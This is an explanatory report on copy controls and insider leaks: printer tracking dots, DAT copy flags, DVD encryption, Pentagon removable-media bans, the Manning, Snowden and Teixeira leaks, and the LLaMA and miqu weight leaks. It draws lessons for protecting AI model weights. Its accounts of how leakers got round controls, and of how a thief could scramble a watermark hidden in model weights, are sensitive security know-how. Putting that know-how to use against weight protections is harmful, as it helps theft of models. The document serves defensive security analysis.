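The court papers attribute Winner's identification to other evidence. According to the FBI's affidavit, creases in the pages suggested that somebody had printed the report and carried it out by hand. An internal audit then found that six people had printed it, and a check of their work computers showed that Winner had been in email contact with the news outlet. As Anzuoni notes, neither the Justice Department nor the FBI mentioned the dots in their statements about the arrest. The NSA may still have read the dots, but it did not need them to single out Winner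 from the six.

The dots alone could not have identified Winner, because they show only which printer was used and when. Investigators still have to find out who was using it. The Soviet police had the same problem when they matched a page to a typewriter. In Winner's case, the agency's own records supplied the missing information, but investigators in an earlier American case had no such records. After activists stole files from an FBI office in Pennsylvania in 1971 and sent out copies, Xerox identified the model of copier they had used and gave the FBI a list of customers who leased it, but then refused to help further. More than 200 agents worked on the case, and the FBI never prosecuted anyone for the raid.

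### Preventing a copy and identifying the copier

A machine that refuses to copy a banknote prevents the copy, so it works even on people who don't care about being caught. However, it has to recognise what it is protecting. Central banks can put the same mark on every note, but an office printer has no general way to tell a secret report from an ordinary document. Because the printer marks everything, tracing doesn't require recognition, and police can use it for much more than banknotes. By 2007 Europol was handling more requests about other documents than about forged euros, according to *Tracking dots in printers*. This broader use drew objections, and in 2008 the EU's justice commissioner warned that such tracking might violate the right to privacy.

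Tracing prevents copying only if it deters people, or if the police catch someone who would have gone on to make more copies. It can't deter people who have never heard of it, and the public did not learn about the dots until a Dutch journalist revealed them in 2004, about 11 years after the system began running. In papers that the Bureau of Engraving and Printing (1997) sent to the US Secret Service, the manufacturers' association claimed that its decoding software effectively prevented counterfeiting. The association gave no figures, and the central banks' working group spoke of the software's "limited usage".

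The chance that tracing identifies someone is the product of four probabilities: that an investigator recovers a copy, that the mark is still readable, that it leads to a machine, and that the machine leads to a person. If these are 80, 90, 90 and 50 percent, the result is about 32 percent. Investigators often recover counterfeit notes because banks and shops hand them to the authorities. They can also recover a leaked document if a newspaper prints it, but by then it is public. Punishing Winner, who faced at least five years in prison under her plea deal, could not make the report secret again.

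### A watermark in the weights

The closest equivalent to a printer's page marks for an AI model is the forensic watermark that Brown and colleagues hid in one layer of the weights. It holds 128 bits, enough to record the time and which data centre or server a copy came from. Computing the mark for one layer took a tenth of a second on a single Nvidia A100 chip, so an owner could give every stored copy a different code with little computation.

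The method slightly raises or lowers randomly chosen weights in one layer. Each changes by 6σ/√*R*, where σ is the standard deviation of the layer's weights (a measure of how much they vary) and *R* is the number of weights chosen. With 10,000 weights, each one moves by 6 percent of σ. If those 10,000 weights carry one bit, an owner who knows which weights they are and which way each moved can reverse the sign of those that went down and add them all up. The changes then sum to 6σ√*R*, while the original values mostly cancel out, leaving random noise of about σ√*R*. The mark is therefore about six times as large as the noise, although no single weight looks unusual.

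A thief is likely to train the model further, which alters the weights. To protect the mark, Brown and colleagues estimated the direction in which training would push the layer and kept the mark out of that direction. They also added check bits, which let the decoder correct errors. After training on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3 percent of the raw bits were wrong, and the decoder recovered the 128-bit code without error. The margin may have been small, because the 64 check bits can correct only about seven errors. If they left out the error-correcting code's unused positions, the mark had 192 bits, and 3 percent of 192 is about six.

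The watermark test covered further training but not compression. It was much milder than the theft anticipated in the same paper, in which the thief would compress the model heavily before sending it out and then train it to repair the damage. In one of the compression experiments, that repair took a billion training tokens, more than 800 times as many as in the watermark test.

Brown and colleagues also did not test deliberate removal, which the Dresden software shows people will attempt once they know about a mark. A thief could add random noise to the weights, though too much would damage the model. A thief may also be able to scramble the mark without any damage, because Brown and colleagues show elsewhere in the paper that some layers can be transformed so that their numbers change while the model's output stays the same. If a thief did this to a marked layer, the owner might look for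 the code in the wrong places. The owner would still have the original weights, and could try to undo the transformation by comparing them with the stolen copy.

Even a mark that survived would identify only a server and a time. To find the thief, the owner would also need a record of who had access to that server, just as the NSA needed its print records.

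## Copy limits built into digital audio recorders and DVD players

When digital tape recorders arrived in the late 1980s, record companies accepted a weaker limit than the one in copiers that block all copying of banknotes. The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 let home digital recorders copy an original disc but required them to block copying of the resulting tape. Film studios went further by encrypting DVDs so that players could show a film but not copy it. People used ordinary computers to get round both controls.

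### Early attempts to limit digital taping

Ordinary cassettes sound worse with each generation of copying, which discourages long chains of copies. Digital audio tape (DAT) removed that obstacle, because a copy of a copy could sound almost as good as the original. The House Judiciary Committee's report on the bill, *Audio Home Recording Act of 1992* (1992), describes how the industry responded.

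Manufacturers first agreed to give digital audio tape (DAT) machines a different sampling rate from compact discs, which made direct copying impossible. People could still record the disc on a cassette and then copy the cassette onto DAT, with some loss of quality. CBS Records next proposed Copycode, which cut a narrow band of frequencies out of the music so that a recorder could detect the gap and block recording. Congress asked for a test, and the National Bureau of Standards' *Evaluation of A Copy Prevention Method for Digital Audio Tape Systems* found that Copycode harmed the sound, sometimes failed to prevent copying and was easy to bypass.

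In July 1989, record companies and manufacturers agreed to seek a law requiring a different method, the Serial Copy Management System (SCMS).

### How the copy flags worked

SCMS leaves the music alone and sends a few inaudible bits along with it. A technical document in the Congressional Record (1992) defines the two that matter most. The C bit shows whether the owner claims copyright. The L bit shows whether the source is an original, such as a disc from a shop, or a copy. A recorder then has to follow these rules:

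- If the owner claims copyright and the source is an original, it records the music and marks the new tape as a copy.
- If the owner claims copyright and the source is a copy, it refuses.
- If the owner does not claim copyright, it records the music whether or not the source is an original.

The mark on the tape is two bits long. *Technical Reference Document for the Digital Audio Tape Recorder Act of 1990* (Waxman, 1990) lists the codes for an earlier version of the bill: 11 for an original, 10 for a copy, and 00 if the owner claims no copyright.

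Suppose Anna buys a CD and records it on tape A. Her CD player signals that the disc is a copyrighted original, so the recorder copies it and writes the code 10 on the tape. She lends tape A to Ben, who tries to copy it onto tape B. The machine playing tape A reads the 10 and signals that the tape is a copyrighted copy, so Ben's recorder won't record it, even though tape A may sound as good as the CD. If Ben borrows the CD instead, his recorder will copy it, because the disc still counts as an original.

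A vinyl record has no flags. The recorder therefore marks the first tape as an original, which allows one more generation of copies.

| Attempt | Starting from a CD | Starting from a vinyl record |
|---|---|---|
| Original to tape A | Records and writes 10 | Records and writes 11 |
| Tape A to tape B | Refuses | Records and writes 10 |
| Tape B to tape C | There is no tape B | Refuses |

The flags limited copying from copies, but not the number of copies made directly from an original. If everyone who gets a recording makes five copies, three rounds of unrestricted copying produce 155 copies (5 + 25 + 125). With the flags, copying from a CD stops after the first five unless somebody goes back to the disc. But the owner of the disc could make all 155 copies directly, and the House committee acknowledged that the number of such copies was unlimited.

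The system had other gaps. Professional recorders were exempt, and home recorders had to treat a digital signal without flags as an original. People willing to accept lower quality could still copy with an ordinary cassette recorder, which the flags did not affect. The Act banned devices and services whose main purpose was to defeat the system, with damages of up to $2,500 per device. There seem to be no figures for how much taping the flags prevented.

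### Computers and the Rio player

Computers were a much larger gap in the copy limits. At first they were a poor way to copy music, because one CD filled hundreds of floppy disks and a single song took hours to download. The MP3 format then cut audio files to about a twelfth of their size with little loss of quality. Diamond Multimedia's Rio, a cassette-sized player, let people carry roughly an hour of MP3 music away from their computers.

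The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) tried to stop Diamond from selling the Rio, a portable MP3 player, because the device did not use the Serial Copy Management System (SCMS) and Diamond paid no royalties on it. In *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc* (O'Scannlain, 1999), a federal appeals court ruled for Diamond. Under the Audio Home Recording Act, a recording device was one that copied from a "digital musical recording", meaning an object that held only sounds and material incidental to them. The Rio was not a recording device because it copied from a computer's hard drive, which also held programs. The computer was not one either, because its main purpose was to run programs.

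A lower court had objected that this reading would leave the Act with little effect, because any recorder could escape regulation if the music first passed through a computer. The appeals court accepted that this might be true, but found that Congress seemed to have created the loophole deliberately. A later court relied on the ruling to exempt hard drives built into cars, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit describes in *I'm in Love with My Car*.

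Adding SCMS to the Rio would not have helped the record companies. MP3 files generally carried no flags, so a Rio with SCMS would have accepted them and marked them as originals, and other recorders could then have copied them. The Rio that Diamond sold could not send its files to another device. O'Scannlain, who wrote the ruling, concluded that the Rio allowed less copying than SCMS would have permitted.

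The flags probably did little to drive people to computers, which offered free songs and a quick way to find them. People would have wanted both even if digital recorders had allowed unlimited copying. The shift to computers therefore shows that a control can become irrelevant when technology changes, but it is weaker evidence that the control pushed copying onto computers.

Around 2000, a group of companies including IBM and Intel proposed building copy protection into the standard for ordinary hard disks, but the proposal failed after public objections. Biddle and colleagues explained that manufacturers would hesitate to adopt a related control, a detector for hidden marks in music and films, because customers would prefer rival devices that did more without it, unless a law banned those devices. Even with such a law, Biddle and colleagues expected people to defeat a hardware detector within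 days, though buyers would expect to keep the hardware for years.

### A levy on recorders and blank tapes

A levy taxes the means of copying but doesn't prevent copying. Songwriters and music publishers wanted a levy, and they opposed the 1990 bill because it required SCMS but included no payments to them. Some of them also sued Sony. A compromise in June 1991 combined copy flags with royalties, and Congress included both in the 1992 Act.

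Under the law, as given in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 101*, the manufacturer or importer pays 2 percent of the wholesale price of a digital recorder and 3 percent of the price of blank media. The minimum payment for a recorder is $1 and the usual maximum was set at $8, so the maker pays $6 on a $300 recorder and $8, instead of $10, on a $500 one. A blank tape with a wholesale price of $3 brings in 9 cents, of which 6 cents go to a fund mainly for record companies and performers and 3 cents to a fund for songwriters and music publishers.

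In return, copyright owners cannot sue consumers for noncommercial copying with these recorders and media. The levy can be collected without knowing who copied what, so a band pays it even when recording its own songs. It is meant to compensate owners for copies they cannot prevent, and a charge of 9 cents is unlikely to discourage anyone from copying.

Like the flags, the levy did not apply to computers or to media that people mostly used for programs and data. As music copying moved to computers, copyright owners lost both the copying limit and the levy payments.

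### DVD encryption and its defeat

A film on DVD is normally encrypted with the Content Scramble System (CSS). The studios allowed only licensed players and computer drives to decrypt it, and the licensed technology could play films but not copy them, according to the 2000 ruling in *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes*. People could copy the encrypted data to a hard drive, but the trade magazine Widescreen Review explains that the copy would not play without the original disc in the drive.

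Stevenson (1999), in *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System*, used leaked source code to work out the layers of keys in DVD encryption. Each disc stored 409 encrypted versions of its own disc key, and each player had a small set of player keys that could decrypt some of them. The player then used the disc key to decrypt a title key, which in turn decrypted the film. Every player therefore had to contain secret keys that also worked on other people's discs.

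In September 1999, the Norwegian teenager Jon Johansen and two others reverse engineered a licensed player and found the algorithm and keys, according to The IT Law Wiki. The result was DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption. The project seems to have begun as an effort to play DVDs on Linux, a free operating system that had no DVD player.

Stevenson showed that an attacker could find a disc key without a player key. Each disc carried a check value that a player used to confirm it had the right disc key, and an attacker could use the same value to test guesses. The studios could presumably have left a leaked player key off future discs, but that would not have stopped this attack.

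The keys were only 40 bits long, a limit that Stevenson attributes to US export rules. That allows about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) possible keys, and other people had already found keys by trying them all. Flaws in the cipher reduced the work to about 34 million (2²⁵) steps. Stevenson's program recovered a disc key in under 18 seconds on a 450 MHz home computer.

Eight studios sued over the online publication of DeCSS and won. An appeals court upheld the decision in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), but by then the code was widely available. DVDs remained a huge commercial success. Biddle and colleagues noted that the encryption was broken soon after better compression, larger disks and faster connections had made it practical to share films. Until then, large file sizes had probably protected films as well as the encryption did.

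### Why one unprotected copy can be enough

Biddle and colleagues argued that once a few people defeat a protection, everyone else can copy from them. An expert is not always needed, because a copy may leak before the publisher protects it. The argument assumes that people will copy a work that interests them and that they are connected by fast networks.

The blog Freedom to Tinker (2002) summed up the argument as "break once, infringe anywhere" and took it to mean that copy prevention must be perfect wherever file sharing is widespread. Biddle and colleagues focused more on how well connected the people copying are, and argued that even weak protection is highly effective if people share only within small, isolated groups.

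Suppose one buyer in 10,000 can break the protection, and buyers share only within separate groups of 50. About 0.5 percent of the groups will contain someone who can break it, so 99.5 percent of buyers will never get an unprotected copy. If a million buyers are all connected, about 100 of them can break the protection, and any one of them can supply the rest. Real networks fall between these extremes, so the protection's effectiveness depends partly on how quickly copies spread. In 2002 songs spread easily, but Biddle and colleagues thought that only very determined or price-sensitive people would download a film they could rent for a few dollars.

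They also predicted from this argument that a shop would probably earn more by selling songs without copy protection. If a free, unprotected version of a song is available, protection makes the paid version less useful than the free one.

### Music sales after labels removed copy protection

Record labels later made it possible to test that prediction by removing digital rights management (DRM), software that restricts what a buyer can do with a file, from the downloads they sold. The four major labels did this at different times, so *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail* (Zhang, 2014) could compare albums that had lost their DRM with albums that still had it.

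Zhang's study of DRM removal and music sales covered 5,864 albums by 634 artists, according to Boing Boing's *Study shows removing DRM increased music sales*. Its monthly sales figures ran from January 1992 to June 2012, as listed in Copyright Evidence's *Zhang (2012)*. Zhang found that removing DRM increased digital sales by 10 percent on average, with a 30 percent rise for lower-selling albums and no benefit for the top sellers. In an earlier draft, covered in TorrentFreak's *What Piracy?*, sales of older albums that had sold fewer than 25,000 copies rose by 41 percent.

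The comparison accounted for release dates, genre and regular changes in sales. But the labels chose when to remove DRM, so some of the increase may have come from any changes they made to prices or promotion at the same time.

Sales may have risen because buyers valued files that they could play on any device, or because they shared songs with friends who then bought the albums. The sharing explanation fits the pattern better, since friends have more to discover among obscure albums than among hits. If it is right, DRM had been preventing some sharing even though unprotected copies were available elsewhere. However, Zhang measured sales, not sharing, and the top sellers might have gained some buyers while losing others to piracy.

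On either explanation, a restriction that determined copiers could easily avoid still changed what ordinary customers did. Biddle and colleagues were right that protection could cost a seller money, but protection can still have an effect once a free copy exists, because many people will not look for that copy or take the trouble to use it.

### From songs to model weights

DVD buyers had an encrypted copy of the film and a player with the keys to decrypt it. Customers of a closed AI model have neither the encrypted weights nor the keys, so even an expert customer has no file to decrypt.

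The comparison with DVDs fits better if several companies host the same model. Johansen's group needed only one licensed player to expose a system that all players shared. If several hosts protect the weights with the same hardware or software, an attacker who finds a flaw at one may be able to use it at the others. But the developer can repair or shut down servers under its control, whereas the film studios could not change the discs and players that people already had at home.

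Copy flags would do little to protect weights from theft, because a thief could convert the file to a format without flags and run it on machines that ignore them. A levy would be no better, since it can compensate a songwriter for lost income but cannot undo the harm if someone uses a stolen model for an attack.

Small obstacles are also less useful against people who steal weights than against people who share music. Zhang's results concern ordinary customers, many of whom would give up at a minor inconvenience, whereas a state that wants a frontier model can pay experts to spend months getting around the obstacles. Such obstacles may still stop an employee from copying weights to a less secure machine for convenience. But if they make permitted work too difficult, they could give employees a reason to keep extra copies where the controls do not apply.

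## Bans on removable storage in classified US networks

Unlike record companies and film studios, which tried to control machines in millions of private homes, the US Department of Defense owns its computers and can decide which of them may write to a disc or a USB drive. It keeps classified files on networks that have no connection to the public internet, a separation called an air gap. Staff still have to move files across the gap, often on removable media. The department began restricting these media in 2008, but over the next 15 years three insiders (people with legitimate access) still took out large numbers of classified documents.

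### The 2008 ban on flash drives

In 2008 someone in the Middle East used a thumb drive to move data from an unclassified military network to a classified one, according to CHDS, a US homeland security school. A malicious program went with it. The program spread undetected on both kinds of network and could have sent data to foreign-controlled servers, the Associated Press (2010) reported, citing an article by William Lynn, the deputy defense secretary. Lynn called the incident the most significant breach of US military computers ever. Brookings' *Insiders doubt 2008 Pentagon hack was foreign spy attack* describes doubts that a foreign intelligence service was responsible.

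US Strategic Command, which oversaw the defence of military networks, banned flash media in November 2008. In the announcement, quoted in Washington Technology's *To USB or not to USB* (2010), it blamed memory sticks, thumb drives and camera cards for letting in malicious software. The ban was therefore meant to stop infections, not to stop staff from taking files out.

Accounts differ on what the ban covered. IEEE Spectrum's *DoD Confirms Flash Drive Breached its IT Security in 2008* lists many suspended devices, including digital cameras, handheld computers and printers. Wired's *Pentagon Lifts Thumb Drive Ban* (2010) says it covered CDs. The military's news service mentions only thumb drives and other flash media.

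Strategic Command allowed flash media again on 12 February 2010 for mission-essential work, according to the official account *Military officials ease thumb drive, flash media bans* (Garamone, 2010). Staff could use only drives that the government had bought and inventoried, and units in Afghanistan and Iraq had priority for kits that scanned the drives. Officials could audit users and drives at random.

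During the ban, people switched at least some legitimate copying to other methods, though Garamone gives no figures for these. Strategic Command's deputy commander, Vice Admiral Carl Mauney, expected some units to decline the new permission to use flash drives because their staff now managed well without them. A cyber defence specialist at the command told Wired that little had changed since 2008 and that the command lacked the support to enforce a ban indefinitely.

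### Manning's discs

Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied files from SIPRNet onto writable discs while the ban on flash media was still in force. SIPRNet, the Defense Department's network for information classified Secret, had between 400,000 and 500,000 users.

Manning told the court in *Statement in Support of Providence Inquiry* (2013) that the discs began as backups. Her training had taught her to keep several copies of her work because computers in the field often crashed and the network was slow. In late December 2009 she started saving every "significant activity" report from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Each country's reports took about a week to download in the background, and all of them fitted on one rewritable CD after compression. She labelled her discs and stored them in the open.

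*United States v. Manning*, the Army appeals court opinion published on FindLaw, describes how Manning took a disc to her living quarters, copied the reports to her own laptop and then to a memory card, and uploaded them to WikiLeaks while on leave in Maryland in January 2010. The ban on flash media in military networks did not affect the memory card because she used it on her personal laptop.

After returning to Iraq, Chelsea Manning used discs to take out 700 assessments of detainees at Guantánamo Bay. She also downloaded about 250,000 State Department cables with Wget, a free program that fetches files in bulk. She told a hacker in an online chat that she had brought in a music disc labelled "Lady Gaga", erased the music and written the files in its place. Her colleagues routinely carried discs of music and films in and out, and nobody suspected her.

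The ban on flash drives probably did not cause Manning to switch to discs, because she was already making discs for her work. It may have made her unit rely on them more. The ban was designed to stop malicious software, and it still let her remove files on discs, an ordinary method that looked approved.

### Blocking, allowlists and transfer stations

The defense secretary ordered two studies in August 2010, after WikiLeaks published thousands of classified documents about the war in Afghanistan. Takai and Ferguson (2011), in *Joint Statement for the Record*, told a Senate committee that the studies had found that units in the field relied too heavily on removable media and that the department had little ability to detect unusual behaviour on its classified networks. SIPRNet also gave users access to large amounts of data with few or no controls.

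The quickest remedy was to stop computers from writing to removable media. By March 2011 the department had done this on all but about 12 percent of its SIPRNet machines. Takai and Ferguson called the remaining machines "few", but a news report reposted by Vulners gives a total of some 220,000 computers, so roughly 26,000 could still write to removable media.

The department combined several controls, which work in different ways:

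- Port blocking makes a computer refuse to use a port or drive. Technicians can remove the drive, delete the software that writes CDs, or change the computer's settings. On SIPRNet they mostly used the Host Based Security System, security software whose rollout the Pentagon had accelerated after the 2008 infection. It disabled writing and reported every unauthorised attempt. A computer that can read a disc but not write one would have stopped Manning's method, but it could still pick up an infection.
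- A device allowlist admits only approved equipment. A USB device identifies its maker and model when someone plugs it in, and often gives a serial number, which the computer checks against a list. This keeps out a drive bought in a shop. It does not stop an insider who has an approved drive, and a skilled attacker can program a device to give a false identity.
- A two-person transfer station is a designated computer that can write to removable media only when two people take part. Typically one requests the transfer and the other checks the files and approves it.
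- A print log records who printed which document and when. It leaves the printer working, but a supervisor can look for odd patterns, and investigators can search it after a leak. The NSA used such records to narrow its search for Reality Winner to six people.

The benefit of a second person depends on how carefully that person checks. If one employee in 1,000 would steal files and the station paired people at random, a thief would have only a one in 1,000 chance of getting a willing accomplice. But the thief doesn't need an accomplice if the partner is too busy or too trusting to check the transfer before approving it.

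### Snowden's workstation

Edward Snowden was a contractor who maintained computer systems for the NSA in Hawaii. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) dates his mass downloading to July 2012. He used Wget, as Manning had, and a similar tool. The NSA kept both on its networks for administrators. He also searched other employees' network drives and persuaded several colleagues to give him their security credentials. Moving large amounts of data was part of his job, so the downloads set off no alerts. When another administrator asked why he was using so much storage, he gave an explanation that fitted his duties.

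Snowden needed a particular kind of workstation to get the files out of the building. The NSA in Hawaii was replacing desktop computers with simple terminals that ran everything on a server. During the change, some staff had a full desktop computer that acted as a terminal, and Snowden asked for one in August 2012. The committee says this gave him a loophole, but it redacted the details of the copying. According to the technology site Motherboard, he left with thumb drives.

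Snowden moved to a different NSA building in spring 2013 and no longer had that type of workstation at his desk. He drove 20 minutes back to his old desk after hours whenever he wanted to remove documents. The NSA's controls apparently restricted him to certain machines, which made the theft less convenient and gave colleagues a chance to notice him. The controls did not prevent the theft, because he could still use one suitable machine.

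The committee says Snowden took 1.5 million documents, but the number is disputed. Snowden objected that the figure seemed to come from a project his managers had authorised, and Techdirt's *House Intel Committee Says Snowden's Not A Whistleblower* (2016) argues that he handled that many for work but took far fewer. By August 2016 the press had published or mentioned less than 0.1% of the committee's total, or fewer than 1,500 documents, so the true number could lie anywhere between that and 1.5 million.

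Snowden's case did not test the restrictions that followed Manning's. Takai and Ferguson described blocked drives on SIPRNet, but Snowden took documents from the NSA's internal network and from JWICS, a separate network for Top Secret material. The committee concluded that simple measures would have greatly reduced what he took or stopped him. It named automatically detecting tools like Wget, disabling removable media on the computers of staff who did not need it, and requiring two people for transfers.

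This is plausible, but an administrator might have been able to justify an exemption from the media ban, and colleagues who lent Snowden their credentials might also have approved his transfers. The committee's evidence was second-hand, too. Its staff did not interview Snowden or his co-workers, to avoid interfering with a prosecution, and relied on officials who had read reports of interviews with the co-workers.

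### Why exceptions accumulate

The NSA responded to Snowden's disclosures with 40 security measures. One was to reduce the number of "data transfer agents", the staff allowed to move data on removable media. In August 2016 the Department of Defense Inspector General found that the number had risen.

The NSA had kept its list of agents by hand, and the file became corrupted in the months before Snowden's disclosures, so nobody knew how many there were. In January 2014 the agency made everyone who wanted approval as an agent apply again. It compared the number of applications with an earlier estimate that it could not support, declared a reduction and marked the measure complete. The number of approved agents then rose steadily until at least March 2015. The auditors recommended that the NSA regularly check how many agents it needed. The NSA replied that its mission requirements shifted daily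 and that it had to balance them against security.

Exceptions accumulate partly because a person asking for permission usually has a task that cannot wait, while the added risk from one more agent is small and hard to see. Removing the permission later requires somebody to check whether the task has ended. Suppose that each month managers approve 20 new agents and remove 1 percent of existing ones. The number will climb towards 2,000, where removals equal approvals. If every permission instead expired after a year without renewal, the same rate of approvals would produce only 240 agents.

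The exceptions also matter more than their share of the machines suggests. If each of SIPRNet's about 26,000 exempt computers had a 1 in 100,000 chance of being misused in a given year, the chance of at least one misuse that year would be about 23 percent. Two-person control could reduce the risk at each machine, but only if the department knew which machines and people were exempt.

### Teixeira's notes and photographs

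Jack Teixeira, a computer specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, leaked classified information without needing a USB port. He had access to JWICS so that he could maintain it. The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) cites an FBI assessment that he began posting classified information on Discord, a chat platform, as early as February 2022. At first he posted text he had rewritten. Around January 2023 he began posting photographs of documents that he had reportedly taken home because he feared being caught transcribing at work.

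He had reason to worry, because in September 2022 a colleague saw him copying intelligence onto a sticky note and confronted him. Someone told him to shred the note, but nobody checked whether he did or what it said. If the reported motive is right, closer attention to his note-taking led him to print documents instead. His unit had no permission controls to monitor print jobs and no rules for printed material. On night shifts, his three-person crew was sometimes alone in the facility, mainly to answer phones and monitor the heating and ventilation, and its members could spend hours unsupervised.

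CBS News refers to dozens of printed documents that leaked online, while Nextgov's *USAF cracks down on ‘need to know’ violations* (2023) refers to hundreds.

The Inspector General considered Teixeira's actions the main cause, but also blamed his unit. Members knew of up to four incidents in which he had looked at intelligence or shown suspicious knowledge of it. His superiors twice ordered him to stop. Three people who knew they had a duty to report him to security officials deliberately left out details, and members of the unit feared that the officials might "overreact". A proper report could have shortened the leak by several months. The unit had also encouraged its technicians to attend weekly intelligence briefings, which made it harder to question whether Teixeira needed to see what he was reading. The Air Force disciplined 15 people.

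A print log might have helped, because a technician who maintains a network has little reason to print intelligence reports at night. But someone would have had to read the log and report what it showed, and his colleagues had already noticed similar behaviour without acting on it properly.

### Why the same ban works better for weights

WikiLeaks published 400,000 of the Iraq reports that Manning had put on her disc. A CD holds about 700 megabytes, so the reports averaged less than 2 kilobytes each after compression. The published weights of Kimi K3 are 1.56 terabytes and would fill more than 2,200 CDs. The table compares what the three insiders took with what a thief would need to copy Kimi K3 by the same routes.

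| Route | What the insiders took | Copying Kimi K3's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Writable CD | Manning's Iraq and Afghanistan reports, on one disc | More than 2,200 discs |
| USB drive | Snowden's files, number disputed | One 2-terabyte drive |
| Printouts, later photographed | Dozens or hundreds of Teixeira's documents | About 520 million pages |
| Transcription | Paragraphs that Teixeira rewrote | Almost 10,000 years of typing, at ten minutes a page |

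A ban on removable media blocks a larger share of the ways to steal model weights than of the ways to steal documents. Someone who wants a secret document can still print it, photograph it or remember the important part. Under such a ban, someone who wants weights has to send the file over a network or steal a machine or disk that already holds it.

An AI company could also keep the ban strict more easily than the Pentagon could. The Pentagon exempted some computers because troops had to move data to allied networks and weapons, and thousands of people may have had a good reason to carry a file. An AI company can move weights between its own servers over a network, so very few employees should need to carry them. Some exceptions will probably remain, since even the draft standard for the most secure AI facilities allows encrypted disks. But a short list of exceptions is easier to check, and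 the second person at a transfer station could question a request for a terabyte more easily than they could judge thousands of short reports.

A single exception to a ban on removable storage is enough for someone to copy a whole model, because it fits on one drive. Large transfers may not look suspicious in a company whose engineers handle huge files every day, just as Snowden's downloads did not stand out at the NSA. Blocking ports also does not stop someone from pulling a disk out of a server. Defense Department auditors who visited four NSA sites in 2016 found unlocked server racks at three of them.

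## Leaked models and stolen AI secrets, from LLaMA to the Google espionage case

Manning, Snowden and Teixeira took documents, but model weights have leaked too. In the two best-known leaks, the developer had already given copies to outsiders. Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and the French company Mistral gave a later model to a few early customers. The case of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, is closer to Snowden's. He spent almost a year copying confidential files about AI chips and data centres, but took no weights.

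### LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA, a language model in four sizes, on 24 February 2023. At the time, Google and OpenAI let outsiders use their newest models only through a website or an API. Meta sent the model files, including the weights, to researchers it approved case by case, according to CyberScoop. On 3 March, someone posted a link to a torrent of the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Torrent users download pieces of a file from one another, so there is no central server to shut down. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described the leak as the first time a major technology company's proprietary model had leaked to the public.

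The files were small by today's standards. The four versions had about 7, 13, 30 and 65 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the largest took up 130 gigabytes and the whole set took up about 230 gigabytes, roughly a seventh the size of Kimi K3. One download script fetched everything in under two hours. Within days a user had shrunk the largest version to one byte per weight and was running it on a single rented Nvidia chip for $1.50 an hour.

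Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaker had left in the copy a unique identifier meant to trace leaks. If so, Meta could have worked out whose copy it was, much as police can trace a page to a printer by its yellow dots. Nobody seems to have confirmed the report, and the torrent was still available several days later. Someone proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's page on the code-sharing site GitHub, next to the application form for researchers.

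Meta tried to have the copies removed. In its *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated 20 March, Meta accused GitHub of hosting the material or helping people to download it. GitHub applied the notice to a network of 403 linked repositories because Meta alleged that all or most of them infringed as much as the original. Meta also asked Hugging Face to take down at least one page. In *Legal issue(s)*, osanseviero, the Hugging Face staff member who posted the notice, invited Meta and the page's owner to comment in public.

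These requests closed some convenient sources, but people could still use the torrent. The requests probably most affected people who meant to obey the law. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, pointed out that Stanford researchers were withholding the weights of Alpaca, their own variant of LLaMA, while they discussed the matter with Meta. It predicted that bad actors would just use the leaked files. There seems to be no count of how many people downloaded LLaMA before or after the requests, so it is unknown how much they reduced downloads.

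Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on 6 June. They put the word "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta should have known that a model with so few protections would spread. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and what technical safeguards it had used to keep the files from the public.

The risk of a leak depends heavily on how many researchers have the file. If Meta had approved 1,000 people who acted independently, the overall chance of a leak would have stayed below 50 percent only if each person had less than about a 0.07 percent chance of passing on the file. Vetting can exclude people with no research record, but it cannot plausibly establish that an applicant is that trustworthy.

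No control on Meta's own servers, such as blocking USB ports or capping outbound traffic, would have prevented the LLaMA leak, because Meta deliberately sent the files to approved researchers. The senators asked about keeping the weights on Meta's machines and letting researchers use them there. That would have helped, but the senators acknowledged that access to the full model allows kinds of research and testing that are harder to do on a closed system. Meta could also have encrypted the files so that only approved chips could unlock them. Every laboratory would then have needed those chips, and anyone who wanted to study or alter individual weights would still have needed a way to see them.

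In July 2023 Meta let almost anyone download LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, so there was no point in leaking it. Mistral used Llama 2 as the starting point for the next model that leaked.

### miqu

In late January 2024 a model called miqu-1-70b appeared on Hugging Face, and someone posted a link to it on 4chan. Users suspected that it came from Mistral, which often released models with little publicity, and some thought the company had leaked it deliberately. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* quotes a post on X in which Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer. Mensch described the file as a compressed and watermarked version of an old model, which Mistral had built from Llama 2 to start work quickly with selected customers.

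The compression stored each weight in fewer bits. Seventy billion weights take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, but only 35 gigabytes at four bits each, which fits on a cheap USB stick. Rounding the weights this way discards information, so nobody could recover Mistral's exact original from the leaked file.

The compressed copy still worked well. In most of the first tests by users, it equalled or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's strongest open model, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. On one benchmark, only GPT-4 did better. These tests were informal and took place in the first days after the leak, but they consistently showed that the copy was useful.

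The watermark did not stop the employee from posting the model or anyone else from downloading it. Mistral may have used it to identify which customer was the source, if each customer's copy had its own mark. Mensch did not explain how the company traced the leak, and Mistral could also have found the source by asking its few early customers.

Users disagreed about how serious the leak was. In *Might consider attribution*, a discussion on the page that hosted the files, some called the leak good publicity for Mistral, while another user was angry that people were defending the use of a stolen and unfinished model. Mistral could be relaxed about the leak because it had already replaced the old model, but a developer would have reason to worry if its leaked model could help people make weapons.

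As with LLaMA, the owner had authorised the recipient, so controls on Mistral's own machines could not have prevented the leak. Blocking removable storage or outside uploads at the customer's office might have worked, but Mistral could only have required this by contract and trusted the customer to enforce it. If Mistral had run the model on its own servers instead, the employee would never have had the file.

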